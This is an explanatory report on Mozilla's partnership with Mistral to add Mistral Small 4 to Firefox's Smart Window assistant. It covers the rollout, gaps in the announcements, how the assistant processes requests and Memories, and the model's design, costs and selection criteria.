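# Mozilla's choice of Mistral models for the Firefox Smart Window AI assistant

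## What did Mozilla and Mistral announce?

On 16 September 2026, Mozilla and Mistral announced a partnership that puts Mistral Small 4 into Smart Window, a part of the Firefox web browser, for users in France, the United States and Canada. Mistral is a French company that builds large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which are AI systems that learn from text and generate answers to written requests. Firefox is free and open-source, and runs on computers and phones. Its developer, the Mozilla Corporation, is wholly owned by the non-profit Mozilla Foundation.

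Smart Window is a separate type of Firefox window with a built-in AI assistant that can summarise pages, compare open tabs and answer questions using the person's browsing as context. Mozilla is still testing it in a public beta before a general release. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes it as "completely optional and opt-in".

### The two companies

Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral in 2023 and is its chief executive. The Japanese news site 窓の杜, in *「Firefox」がフランス企業のAIモデル「Mistral Small 4」を導入、「Smart Window」で利用可能に* (2026), described Mistral as a developer of open-weight models with a strong interest in languages other than English, and as a European option alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Mistral sells mainly to organisations, and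 its website lists customers such as the bank HSBC and the chip-equipment maker ASML. The company presents the Firefox deal as a way to reach consumers as well as businesses.

Mozilla has used other developers' models in Smart Window from the start, and it already had some experience with Mistral's. According to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps*, Firefox summarises pages with Apple's AI on recent iPhones. On other supported devices, it uses Mozilla-hosted services that run Mistral Small.

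### From AI Window to the September beta

According to Thurrott's *Mozilla Evolves Smart Window in Firefox Ahead of General Release*, Mozilla announced the project in November 2025 under the name AI Window. Outside testing began the following spring. Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026), dated 21 April, restrict the feature to adults. In *Smart Window Beta Feedback*, a Mozilla employee, laustin, wrote on the company's forum that it was inviting a small number of people from a waitlist. It's FOSS's review of this early version, *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little*, says it was limited to users in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150 or newer.

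On 18 August 2026 Mozilla presented the assistant to a wider public, with new tools for checking answers, summarising open tabs and retracing earlier searches, according to SiliconANGLE's *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant* (2026). Another employee, bkidane, described the new features on the forum in *What's new in Smart Window* and noted that the beta was still in English and limited to the US and Canada. In an exchange that did not mention Mistral, one user replied that they were looking forward to a release elsewhere, and the Firefox team answered with a schedule: France in September, the UK and Germany later in the year, and other major European markets in 2027.

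Smart Window opened in France on schedule with Firefox 155, which came out on 1 September. The first item in Mozilla's *155.0 Firefox Release* (2026) says that the feature is "now available for all users in the USA, Canada, and France". The same item also says that it is "part of a progressive roll out", in which some people get it before others. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the second covers only the improvements released at the same time. Later coverage suggests that it covered more than that. On 24 September, Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) reported that the beta was still "gradually rolling out" and not yet broadly available.

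Mozilla was preparing for Mistral more than five weeks before the public announcement. In its bug tracker, struong's *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155* requests changes to the help page on models, with "Mistral" in the request's title and 1 September as the release date. A contributor had finished the French translation by 10 August. The Mozilla support team's page for the release, *Firefox 155 release information* (2026), lists the opening of France and the "Mistral update" as a single item.

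It is less clear when users first saw the model. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) listed models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, but not Mistral, in its coverage of the Firefox 155 launch. By 18 September, *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI* (Rudra, 2026) described Mistral Small 4 as part of the line-up. The switch therefore probably happened in the first half of September or with the announcement itself.

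On 25 September, a week after the partnership news, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Firefox expands Smart Window beta rollout* that Mozilla was opening the beta to more users. The expansion did not add countries. A day earlier, Linuxiac's article on Mozilla's newly published overview had listed the same three countries as before, with a waitlist for everyone else.

### Where the two announcements differ

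Mozilla and Mistral published separate announcements on 16 September, and the two give different impressions of the deal.

Mozilla writes that Mistral Small 4 "is coming to" the Smart Window beta as a new model, and that users in every market can still pick from "a multitude of other AI models". Mistral writes that Smart Window "is now powered by Mistral models", which, taken alone, suggests that the assistant runs only on Mistral's models.

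Mozilla's wording is accurate on the main point, since Mistral Small 4 is one option among several. Linuxiac counted three built-in models, plus the option of connecting one's own. A user in bkidane's forum thread thanked Mozilla for adding Mistral Small 4 "as an option". Mistral itself uses a weaker phrase two sentences later, saying its technology "will help power" Smart Window. Mozilla's staff use the same verb for other suppliers, as in bkidane's post, which says the search company Exa helps "power" the assistant's web search, so "powered by" seems to mean little more in this part of the industry than that a company is one of the suppliers.

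Mozilla's text also exaggerates somewhat, since the "multitude" consists of two other built-in models. If Rudra is right, Mistral Small 4, a European model, replaced an American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, as the choice labelled "Personalized". Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen kept the other two places, so the number of built-in choices stayed at three.

Mozilla also describes the shared idea behind the partnership as "a new, open-source AI model alternative" to browsers that come with Big Tech's defaults. It would be easy to conclude from this that the two companies had built a model together. Neither of them describes any such project. What Firefox users get is Mistral Small 4, which belongs to Mistral's general range. (Mistral's announcement, oddly, never specifies which of its models is involved.)

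Mistral expected the UK and Germany to follow "later this year", while Mozilla promised only "additional European expansion later this year" on its own blog. Mozilla's team had already named both countries on its forum before September, and Mistral's post carries the byline "By Mistral and Mozilla", so the plan seems to have been Mozilla's as well as Mistral's. It is unclear why Mozilla left the countries out of its own post.

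Mozilla presents the arrival of Smart Window in France as part of the partnership news, although Firefox 155 had made it available there two weeks earlier. The two were linked, since Mozilla's support staff had handled France and Mistral as one job. But it is unclear from the public record whether Mozilla wanted a French model because it was launching in France, or would have launched there in September with any model. French support was also incomplete at first. Sneddon (2026) noted in *Firefox 160 release brings new floating 'mini window' mode* that the tool for sorting open tabs into groups became available in French only with Firefox 160 on 10 November.

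### The reasons the companies gave

Mistral gives four reasons why the partnership matters. The first is that open technology needs open channels to reach people, and Firefox is one. Second, Mistral says it fine-tunes its models (trains them further on narrower material) on regional languages and dialects, so that people get AI suited to their own culture rather than imported from another. The third reason is people's control over how they interact with AI. Mistral adds that partners like itself agree to zero data retention, which means they don't keep requests and answers after processing them. The fourth is "putting sovereign AI in everyone's hands".

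Mistral writes of Firefox users "worldwide", but the beta covers only three countries and adds support for only one language, French. "Sovereign AI" normally means AI that a country, an institution or a person can use without depending on foreign suppliers. Mistral's announcement defines it more loosely, as a technology "rooted in user control, transparency and open innovation", which a company from any country could say about its product.

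Mozilla bases its case on market power, warning that a few companies with closed models could end up controlling the browser, the search engine, the AI model and the services that connect them. It briefly explains that it picked Mistral Small 4 after evaluating it for Smart Window and finding its multilingual performance an important part of the fit. Mozilla published no evaluation results with the announcement.

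Both texts quote both chief executives. Enzor-DeMeo says people should not be "chained to one company's self-serving pipeline" and that the browser should be a place where AI providers compete, with room for open source. Mensch calls the companies "two open source advocates" and says together they bring privacy, control and choice to browsing with AI. Neither offers a figure or a verifiable commitment.

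### What the companies did not disclose

The largest gap in the announcement is that neither company says whether one is paying the other. Mistral could be paying Mozilla, as search engines have long paid browser makers to be the default. Mozilla could also be paying Mistral, since somebody has to pay for the computing behind every answer. The direction matters because a fee from Mistral would mean that Mozilla was selling a place in its browser rather than buying a service it judged good. Mozilla writes that it can "integrate and recommend Mistral without removing user choice", but does not explain what recommending involves or whether the agreement requires it.

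The companies also don't say how long the arrangement will last. Mozilla replaced OpenAI's model, a built-in choice, within months of the beta's start, which suggests that it could replace Mistral's models too unless Mistral's contract prevents it.

Mistral is not the exclusive model provider for Smart Window, which still includes models from Google and Alibaba. The companies do not say whether Mistral may make the same deal with a rival browser.

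The announcements also don't specify who operates the computers that run Mistral Small 4 for Firefox users, or in which country. The model is open-weight, so Mistral need not be the host, and Mozilla already runs a Mistral model on its own services for some phones. The remark about zero data retention implies that Mistral handles users' requests in some form, but it doesn't identify a data centre or cloud provider. This is a surprising omission for a partnership that Mistral advertises as sovereign AI.

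Mozilla and Mistral also announced no usage targets and no figure for how many people use Smart Window now. Without a starting number, outsiders will struggle to judge how many consumers the partnership brought Mistral.

### Had the UK and Germany opened by December?

There is no confirmation that Smart Window had opened in the UK or Germany by early December 2026. Linuxiac gave the latest explicit list of countries on 24 September, and neither is on it.

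Later evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Mozilla's roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, updated on 7 October, lists AI features such as form filling and alerts when a page changes, but no new markets. When Firefox 159 brought the page alerts at the end of October, Schäfer covered them at length in *Mozilla Firefox 159* for the German site ComputerBase, and warned that Mozilla was switching them on gradually. He did not mention a German launch, which would surely have been the bigger story for his readers. In November, Sneddon, who writes for a site with a British address, reported the French tab tool but nothing about the UK. Firefox 161 followed on 24 November, according to MDN's *Firefox 161 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026). The summary in Linuxiac's *Mozilla Firefox 161 Adds Per-Site VPN Settings and Classic Themes* (2026) has no Smart Window news.

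Journalists selected these changes from long lists, and Mozilla often releases features in stages, so a small first group in either country could have gone unreported. Still, Mozilla publicised the French launch in its release notes and on its blog, and it would probably have publicised two larger launches too. Both countries were most likely still waiting, with less than four weeks left in the year that Mistral and the Firefox team had named.

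## How does Smart Window answer a question?

Smart Window divides the work of answering a question between the user's computer, Mozilla's servers and outside companies. In its privacy notice, Mozilla gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to "compare the five different black sneakers I looked at last week". The record of those shoes is in the Firefox history on the user's computer, but the model that writes the comparison usually runs elsewhere. Ziade (2025), a Mozilla engineer who worked on the server side of the project, explained in *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* that small, specialised models work well on a personal computer, while models that can handle complex conversations still need a server.

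The sneaker question goes through these stages:

| Stage | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Sorting the question into chat or search | User's computer |
| Searching the browsing history | User's computer |
| Reopening the matching pages | User's computer, which contacts the shops' websites |
| Adding Memories and assembling the request | User's computer |
| Receiving the request and passing it on | Mozilla |
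| Writing the answer | The model's operator |
| Searching the web, if necessary | Exa, a search company |
| Showing and saving the answer | User's computer |

Mozilla's notice provides this outline. The Firefox source code, which anyone can read on the code-search site Searchfox, adds detail about the stages that run on the user's computer, but it doesn't cover the software on Mozilla's servers.

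### Chat or search

Users can type a question on the New Tab page or in a sidebar next to the page they are viewing. The box on the New Tab page also takes web addresses and searches, so an intent classifier, a small model on the user's computer, first sorts the text into chat or search.

In a test file on Searchfox, the developers expect "look up the best pizza in SF" to count as a search and "tell me a joke" to count as a chat. The file also refers to a list of phrases that always count as chat, so the classifier seems to combine a model with some fixed rules. Mozilla uses the sneaker question as an example of a chat.

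Searches go to the user's usual search engine, as do chat questions that the assistant can't answer well. The assistant may first rewrite the query using Memories, browsing context or earlier chats. A company such as Google could therefore receive a query that reflects things the user never typed, and would handle it under its own privacy terms. Users can also switch between chat and search themselves, according to Mozilla's product page, *Built for getting stuff done*.

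### Finding the sneakers

The assistant looks for the shoes among the titles and addresses of pages in the person's history. Comments in the code describe a search that uses "semantic embeddings", which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a page about "low-top trainers" can match a question about sneakers. The comments also mention page descriptions, which Mozilla does not list in its notice. According to the comments, the method works poorly for broad categories such as games, films and news, and the developers have added a temporary workaround for those.

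Titles and addresses aren't enough to compare five pairs of shoes, so the assistant reopens the matching pages in the background and copies the relevant text. Firefox presumably fetches the current version of each page. If a shop has changed a price since the user's visit, the comparison would show the new price, and it might leave out a page that the shop has removed.

According to Mozilla's main support page, *Get started with Smart Window*, the assistant cannot access activity in Private Windows, passwords, payment information, unread emails or files on the computer. The code also restricts it to web addresses that begin with "http" or "https". Users can keep a page out of a history search by deleting it from their history or bookmarks.

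Next, the assistant checks the user's Memories for anything relevant. If one of them recorded an interest in trail running, the assistant might put more emphasis on grip in its comparison. Both this check and the history search rely partly on models that run on the user's computer. Mozilla warns that on machines with less than 4 GB of available memory, the assistant won't use Memories to personalise its answers and may be less able to search the history.

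When a question involves a place, Firefox can also include the user's approximate location. It estimates the location from the user's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, and reduces it to a city, region and country. According to the code comments, Firefox keeps this estimate only in temporary memory and doesn't write it to the browser's settings.

### What the model receives

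Firefox combines the question, the page text and any relevant Memories into a prompt, the full text that the model works from. It sends the prompt to the Mozilla proxy, a server that forwards it to the model the user has chosen. If that model is Mistral Small 4, this is the step that uses Mistral's technology.

The model's operator sees Mozilla's IP address instead of the user's and, according to Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*, receives no unique identifier for the user's browser or computer. However, the proxy can't make the contents of a request anonymous. If one of the reopened pages showed the shopper's name or delivery address, and the assistant copied that part, the operator would receive it too. Ziade noted that hosted models take prompts as readable text because the industry has no standard way to keep them encrypted while a model processes them.

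Ziade described designing the proxy's server software to also manage usage limits and handle failures by outside providers. To enforce a daily limit, Mozilla presumably has to know which account is making a request, even though the model's operator doesn't.

The source code suggests that Firefox and the model go through several rounds to answer a question, although Mozilla's notice could be read to mean that Firefox gathers everything it needs and sends a single prompt. The code defines "tools", which are Firefox functions that the model can call, and one of them returns the text of a web page. In the sneaker example, the model would probably first call a history search for last week's dates, receive a list of titles, and then request the text of the five pages before writing the comparison. Each round would pass through the proxy.

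A model in Smart Window therefore has to choose the right tool, specify the right dates and pick the right pages, as well as write well. A mistake in any of these choices could spoil the answer. Long exchanges are also slow, because the model has to process more text each time. The developers have begun to remove repeated copies of the same page from the prompt, and they also plan to shorten old page text and search results.

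Replacing one model with another is technically fairly easy. Mozilla's *Architecture* documentation lists support for services that use OpenAI's request format, which Ziade called the de facto standard for most model providers. Mozilla can switch between suppliers that accept this format without rebuilding the assistant.

Users can bypass the proxy by connecting a custom model, which they choose themselves and Firefox contacts directly. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains how to connect online services such as OpenRouter and programs such as Ollama that run models on the user's own computer. With a local model, the sneaker prompt would not have to go to Mozilla or a model company. Mozilla warns that Smart Window may not work as expected with custom models.

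### When the model needs the web

The five product pages may not answer all of the shopper's questions, such as which pair has had the best reviews this year. The model may also lack recent information about the shoes, because it learned from text collected in the past. In such cases the assistant searches the web through Exa, without the user having to turn anything on.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Mozilla is bringing AI to Firefox—but only if you want it*, Steven Melendez explained that the model writes a search query, sends it to Exa and uses the results to write its answer. In the notice, Mozilla says that it calls the search partner itself, on the user's behalf and without personal identifiers. The two accounts are consistent if the model writes the query and Mozilla's systems send it. Exa would then receive a query about sneakers, for example, without learning the user's identity.

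Exa maintains its own index and told Melendez that it regularly crawls more than 500 billion web addresses. Mozilla pays Exa for the service.

Mozilla added source citations to answers that draw on Exa in Firefox 155, released in September, and reported that these answers now took about a fifth as long as before. Users can check a claim against the cited page, which is useful because Mozilla warns in its terms of use that answers may be inaccurate or invented.

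### What the user sees

The answer appears in the chat. If the assistant used any Memories, an icon below the answer opens a list of them. The user can delete one that seems wrong or ask for a new answer without any. In the sneaker example, a shopper buying shoes for someone else might well want the new answer.

According to the code on Searchfox, the model can write a short placeholder for each web address, and Firefox replaces it with the real link. This probably makes the model less likely to garble a long address. Firefox then saves the conversation in a database on the user's computer and doesn't copy it to their other devices.

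### How Memories are made

Memories come from the user's chats in Smart Window and their browsing in both Smart and Classic Windows. When someone starts using the assistant, Firefox may draw on up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit it reaches first, according to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*. The assistant can therefore have some idea of a person's interests before the first conversation.

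Firefox prepares this material on the user's computer. The relevant file on Searchfox refers to functions that collect recent visits, group them into sessions and select the top results. It also refers to Firefox's system for contacting language models, so a model evidently writes the Memories. By default, this processing happens on a Mozilla server. The server returns short statements such as "Plans trips to Austin", which Firefox stores on the user's computer.

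In its notice, Mozilla gives the example of someone who searches for vegan restaurants, chats about vegan substitutes in recipes and asks whether Oreos are vegan. The assistant may infer an interest in veganism, and if the person later asks for a dinner recipe, it will probably suggest a vegan one. Mozilla tries to filter out Memories about sensitive topics such as health, finance and legal matters, but says only that the filters "help prevent" them.

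Firefox updates Memories in the background while Smart Window is open. Any of these can set off an update:

- The user visits at least 30 new pages after the last update.
- The user makes at least 10 visits within 60 days, and their browsing changes noticeably, for example because they have taken up a new topic.
- The user sends at least 10 new messages to the assistant.

Memories expire after a "limited period", which Mozilla doesn't specify, unless later activity suggests they are still relevant. Deleting browsing history doesn't remove the Memories that came from it, because Firefox stores them separately. Someone who clears their history to hide a surprise present would also have to delete the matching Memory. Turning off learning isn't enough either, since the assistant keeps using the Memories it already has.

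Mozilla describes Memories as optional, but It's FOSS found during setup that Firefox had already ticked the boxes for learning from chats and browsing, so people who click through quickly will have both turned on. In a March 2026 test, a writer at OMG! Ubuntu was unhappy to find Memories based on searches and site visits from long before he had enabled the feature. Mozilla's 60-day window would explain at least part of that.

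On its support page about Memories, Mozilla also writes, confusingly, that the data "is not accessible to Mozilla". This can only apply to the Memories stored on the user's computer, because Mozilla explains in the next paragraph that its servers briefly process the browsing data used to create them.

### Requirements and daily limits

Smart Window works only in Firefox for desktop computers. Users need a Mozilla account and must be at least 18.

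Mozilla sets a daily limit on chats but doesn't publish the number on its support page. Users who reach the limit can keep browsing in Smart Window but can't use the assistant again until midnight Eastern Time, which is normally 6 a.m. in France.

### How it differs from the sidebar chatbots

Firefox already offered AI chatbots in its sidebar, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. These are available in Classic and Private Windows, and they can't access the user's open tabs or browsing history. A shopper who asked one of them the sneaker question would have to name the shoes or provide links to them.

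Smart Window's assistant automatically uses the current page when the user asks something in the sidebar, and it can search weeks of browsing history for other pages. Users can still ask a sidebar chatbot to summarise a page, which gives the chatbot only that page. Until recently, Firefox sent the page's text to the chatbot's provider, but long pages were sometimes cut off. Since Firefox 159, it has sent the page's address instead, Schäfer reported.

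This access is the main practical reason to use Smart Window, since many of the same models are available elsewhere. It is also why Mozilla needs Memories, history search and a proxy, none of which a simple sidebar chatbot requires.

### From answering questions to acting on them

At first, the assistant could only read pages. In the March test, OMG! Ubuntu's writer found that it couldn't click, fill in forms or shop. The writer thought it sensible to leave these features out, given the legal trouble they had caused for Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity.

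Mozilla's *152.0.6 Firefox Release* (2026) announced on 14 July that users could select text on a page and ask the assistant to summarise or explain it. A week later, Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026) introduced a way to choose a model from within the assistant. The July version of Mozilla's main support page had no section on web search or managing tabs. It stated that the assistant couldn't take actions on the user's behalf, such as clicking buttons, completing purchases, booking flights or changing browser settings.

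That changed in August, when Mozilla announced the two new features. Mendes (2026) reported them the same day in *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more*. Belfiore (2026), in *Firefox*, described a third, which shows small previews of pages to help users recognise one they have visited before. By September, the support page explained how to ask the assistant to group or close tabs, with sample requests such as "Close my tabs about travel".

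Mozilla left the older statement further down the same page, so the page described the assistant as able to close tabs but unable to act for the user. Mozilla probably meant actions on websites, which make up most of its list of examples. Mozilla is clearer in the privacy notice as it stood on 23 November, where it writes that the assistant can perform "certain actions on your behalf", such as closing or organising open tabs, when the user asks.

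Firefox has two ways of grouping tabs. A typed request is a chat, so it normally goes through Mozilla's proxy to a model. The Organize Tabs button uses a model on the user's own computer, so it can group tabs without sending anything to a server. According to the code comments, this model receives only the tabs' titles.

Mozilla released Firefox 159 on 27 October, according to MDN's *Firefox 159 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026), and added the ability for the assistant to watch pages. The user types "/watch" in the chat and describes a change to look for, such as a lower price or the return of a sold-out product. When Firefox detects the change, it shows a desktop notification. A Tasks button in the toolbar lists the watched pages. The shopper in Mozilla's example could compare the five pairs of sneakers, choose one and have Firefox watch for a discount.

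Unlike the earlier features, page watching continues after the conversation ends. The code runs the checks on timers inside the browser, so they probably stop when the user closes Firefox. Firefox only alerts the user and leaves the purchase to them. Even so, the feature is somewhat at odds with Mozilla's September statement that the assistant can't "act independently in any way".

Mozilla had listed form filling and changes to settings among the things the assistant couldn't do, but those items may soon be out of date too. By 3 December, the Firefox source code contained a form-filling feature that takes information from tabs the user selects and includes a review step. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, told Melendez in August that Mozilla was testing ways for the AI to change browser settings and write small extensions.

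## What is Mistral Small 4, and why did Mozilla choose it?

Mistral Small 4 is an open-weight model that is cheap to run for its size. Mistral released it on 16 March 2026, six months before the Firefox announcement. Mozilla has not published the results of its Smart Window tests, so the best guide to its thinking is a comparison it published for an earlier Firefox feature. In that case, Mozilla chose a Mistral model over the one that wrote the best summaries. The Mistral model's summaries were nearly as good, and it was fast, much cheaper and open-weight. The same trade-off probably explains much of the choice for Smart Window.

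### How the model works

According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), the model merges three of the company's earlier lines: Magistral for step-by-step reasoning, Pixtral for images and Devstral for programming. It accepts both text and images, and answers in text. It has 119 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to calculate its answers.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional ("dense") model uses all its parameters on every token. Mistral Small 4 is instead a "mixture of experts". Its layers contain 128 smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks 4 of them to process each token. The name "expert" is a little misleading, since the experts divide the work in whatever way proved useful in training, which rarely matches subjects a person would recognise, such as law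 or French.

Four experts out of 128 is about 3%, but Mistral says that about 6 billion of the model's 119 billion parameters, or 5%, are active at a time. The share is higher because some parts of the model work on every token. One is an extra expert that the router can't switch off, according to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide to running the model on one's own servers. Mistral's release post gives a count of 8 billion if one includes the layers that turn text into numbers and back, while Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, the technical description that comes with the download, gives 6.5 billion. All of these counts put the share between 5% and 7%.

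With this design, each token takes roughly as much computation as it would in a dense model of 6 billion parameters, although the whole model can hold far more knowledge than one of that size. The design doesn't save memory. The router could pick any expert for the next token, so the computer has to keep all of them loaded in memory.

Mistral Small 4 is small by industry standards, but few Firefox users could run it at home. vLLM lists the model's native format as 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, so the parameters alone take up about 119 GB. Many laptops have 16 GB of memory. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits each would still leave about 60 GB, and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Mistral AI lists Nvidia data-centre systems as the minimum hardware. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted on release day that the download was 242 GB. That is about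 twice the expected size, so the download may contain 16-bit numbers or two copies of the 8-bit ones.

Mistral released Mistral Small 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notices. Mistral calls this "fully open source". Mozilla's engineers have used a stricter definition. They called an earlier Mistral Small open-weight because Mistral hadn't released the training code or data. The release post for Mistral Small 4 doesn't offer those either.

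The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is 256,000 tokens, or about fifty long web pages of 5,000 tokens each. The shopper in Mozilla's sneaker example would need far less, but the extra room is useful in Smart Window because page text and search results build up over a long conversation. Even when all the text fits, the model can overlook something in the middle of it.

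### Mistral's own test results

Developers can set how much the model reasons before it answers. When set to "none", it answers immediately, in much the same style as its predecessor, Mistral Small 3.2. When set to "high", it first works through the problem in writing, which takes longer and produces many more tokens.

Mistral AI reported that Mistral Small 4, with reasoning turned on, matched or beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored higher with 20% less output. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, it scored 0.72 with answers of about 1,600 characters, while Alibaba's Qwen models needed 5,800 to 6,100 characters for a comparable score.

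These rivals happen to be useful comparisons because Smart Window's beta began with a Qwen model and gpt-oss-120B, and Mistral Small 4 reportedly replaced gpt-oss-120B. The long-document test is also fairly close to what the assistant does when it compares several pages.

But Mistral chose and ran the tests itself, and the results may not apply to Firefox. Mozilla's announcement doesn't say which reasoning setting Smart Window uses. Mozilla may well have turned reasoning off or kept it for harder questions, because people who want a quick summary of a page don't want to wait for it. If so, Firefox users get a weaker version of the model than the one in Mistral's charts.

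Mistral also reported that Mistral Small 4 finished answers in 40% less time than Mistral Small 3 and handled three times as many requests per second. Mistral measured these gains in two different set-ups, one tuned for quick answers and the other for volume, so a company running the model shouldn't expect both at once.

### Where it stands among current models

When Mozilla added Mistral Small 4 to Firefox, Mistral already had a more capable model. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* describes Mistral Medium 3.5 as "frontier-class", meaning that it competes with the most capable models available, and Mistral Small 4 simply as efficient. Mozilla's description of Mistral as a "frontier European AI company" therefore fits the company better than the model Firefox users get.

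Mistral doesn't seem to have replaced the model since. In a later version of the same list, Mistral AI still featured Mistral Small 4, now next to models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek. Those models have context windows of a million tokens, about four times as large as Mistral Small 4's.

The rest of the Smart Window line-up wasn't at the frontier either. The beta opened in spring 2026 with a "lite" version of Google's Gemini 2.5 and a Qwen model whose version number, 2507, refers to July 2025. Mozilla has evidently been looking for models that are good enough for everyday browsing and cheap enough to give away. That seems sensible for an assistant when much of its work is summarising articles, but a user who pays for a leading chatbot will probably find Smart Window weaker on harder questions.

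### What one summary costs

At the end of August 2026, Mistral charged $0.15 for every million tokens that Mistral Small 4 reads and $0.60 for every million that it writes. Suppose that a user asks for a summary of a long web page. The model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 300:

- Reading: 5,000 × $0.15 / 1,000,000 = $0.00075
- Writing: 300 × $0.60 / 1,000,000 = $0.00018
- Total: $0.00093

The summary costs just under a tenth of a cent. Reading the page accounts for about 80% of that, even though each token the model writes costs four times as much as one it reads.

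Other requests cost much more. To compare five pairs of sneakers, the model might read five pages of 5,000 tokens each and write a 600-token answer, for about 0.4 cents. If the shopper then asks three more questions and Firefox sends the pages again each time, the conversation costs more than 1.6 cents, nearly 18 times as much as the single page summary. Reasoning also adds to the cost, since providers normally charge for it as output. Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a page summary would more than double the summary's cost.

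These sums are tiny for one person, but Mozilla doesn't charge for the assistant. If a million people each asked for ten page summaries a day, the bill at list price would be $9,300 a day, or about $3.4 million a year. A few people with automated scripts could add a lot to that. This is why Mozilla limits daily chats. Its support page *Model choices in Smart Window* says that the quota is meant to allow "generous but reasonable daily usage", and that the company considers the cost of running a model when choosing one.

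Mozilla's actual costs could be higher or lower than this estimate. It may have negotiated a discount, or it may run the model on rented computers and pay by the hour. The estimate also leaves out the instructions that Firefox adds to every request, any Memories, and the fees for web searches.

### What Mozilla looks for in a model

Mozilla set out its criteria on the same support page in May 2026, before it added Mistral to the line-up. Its engineers run their own tests because developers' benchmark scores don't show how a model will behave in a browser. They test common tasks such as summarising a page, answering questions about it and comparing products. They also test how the model handles sensitive or harmful content. Cost is the other main consideration.

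Mozilla also compares the models with each other to label them. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote shorter answers than the others and produced them faster, so Mozilla called it "Fast". The labels describe how these models differ in Mozilla's tests, so a "Fast" model may not be fast compared with others on the market.

Mozilla didn't include performance in languages other than English among its May criteria. The beta was in English and limited to North America, so Mozilla had little reason to test for it. By September, with Smart Window opening in France, Mozilla was citing multilingual performance as a reason for its choice. The expansion into Europe seems to have changed what Mozilla wanted from a model.

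Open weights don't appear there either, although the partnership announcement talks about open source. If Mistral did replace gpt-oss-120B, the swap didn't make Smart Window any more open, because OpenAI had released that model's weights under the same Apache 2.0 licence. The Qwen model is also open-weight, and Mozilla has kept Gemini, a closed model, in the line-up throughout. Smart Window therefore had two open-weight models and one closed one both before and after the partnership.

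Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss-120B are also almost the same size, and both are mixtures of experts. The Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, is much larger. The "A22B" in its name means that 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active for each token, which is more than three times the number active in Mistral Small 4. If Mozilla wanted a European model without a large change in its computing costs, gpt-oss-120B was the natural one to replace.

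Without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether Mistral Small 4 clearly beat gpt-oss-120B, narrowly beat it, or did well enough that other considerations could decide the choice, and the criteria would allow any of these.

### The earlier comparison for Shake to Summarize

Mozilla has been more open about how it picked a model for Shake to Summarize, a Firefox for iPhone feature released in September 2025 that summarises a web page when the user shakes the phone. The comparison behind that choice is now old and involved an earlier Mistral Small, but Mozilla wrote that the process helped it plan how to select models for Smart Window.

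According to Mozilla's *Under the hood*, the company started the project in early 2025 with five candidates: Mistral Small, Mistral Nemo, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Jamba 1.5 Mini from the Israeli company AI21. It ran all five on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models.

Each model summarised the same set of web pages. Mozilla then had another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, grade the summaries on four qualities:

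- Coherence: the summary reads logically by itself.
- Consistency: it is faithful to the page and invents nothing.
- Relevance: it covers the most important points.
- Fluency: it is grammatical and well written.

Mozilla averaged the four grades into one score. It used a model as the judge because older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, mostly count the words a summary shares with a reference text, and their scores often don't match human judgment.

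Gemini consistently came first, with Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small close behind. The three were about equal on pages of up to 2,000 tokens, which Mozilla says is roughly the length of an average web page. The gaps widened on longer pages, particularly above 5,000 tokens, which is partly why Mozilla decided not to offer summaries of pages beyond that length. Mistral Small and Gemini were clearly the fastest, both at starting an answer and at writing it.

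Price then counted heavily in Mistral's favour. The table shows the cost of the same summary as before, with 5,000 tokens in and 300 out, at Mozilla's published prices from November 2025. It also includes Mistral Small 4 at Mistral's price from August 2026.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of one summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (earlier version) | $0.10 | $0.30 | 0.06 cents |
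| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 0.09 cents |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.35 | $1.15 | 0.21 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.23 cents |

Mozilla chose Mistral Small because it was "fast" and "inexpensive", had open weights, and produced good summaries. Mozilla would have preferred a fully open-source model but said it "had to settle for open weights". eWeek reported that Mozilla was still using a Mistral Small model for the feature in September 2026.

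The comparison is reasonable product testing, but Mozilla doesn't give the number of pages or their languages, and it doesn't mention having people check GPT-4o's grades. The average is also a crude measure, because a summary with top marks for style and a poor mark for accuracy could tie with one that is decent in every respect. Most readers would much prefer the second.

The prices Mozilla listed can't be the exact figures it used to decide, because they date from two months after the feature came out. They also include the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model Mozilla tested, because the older model was no longer available.

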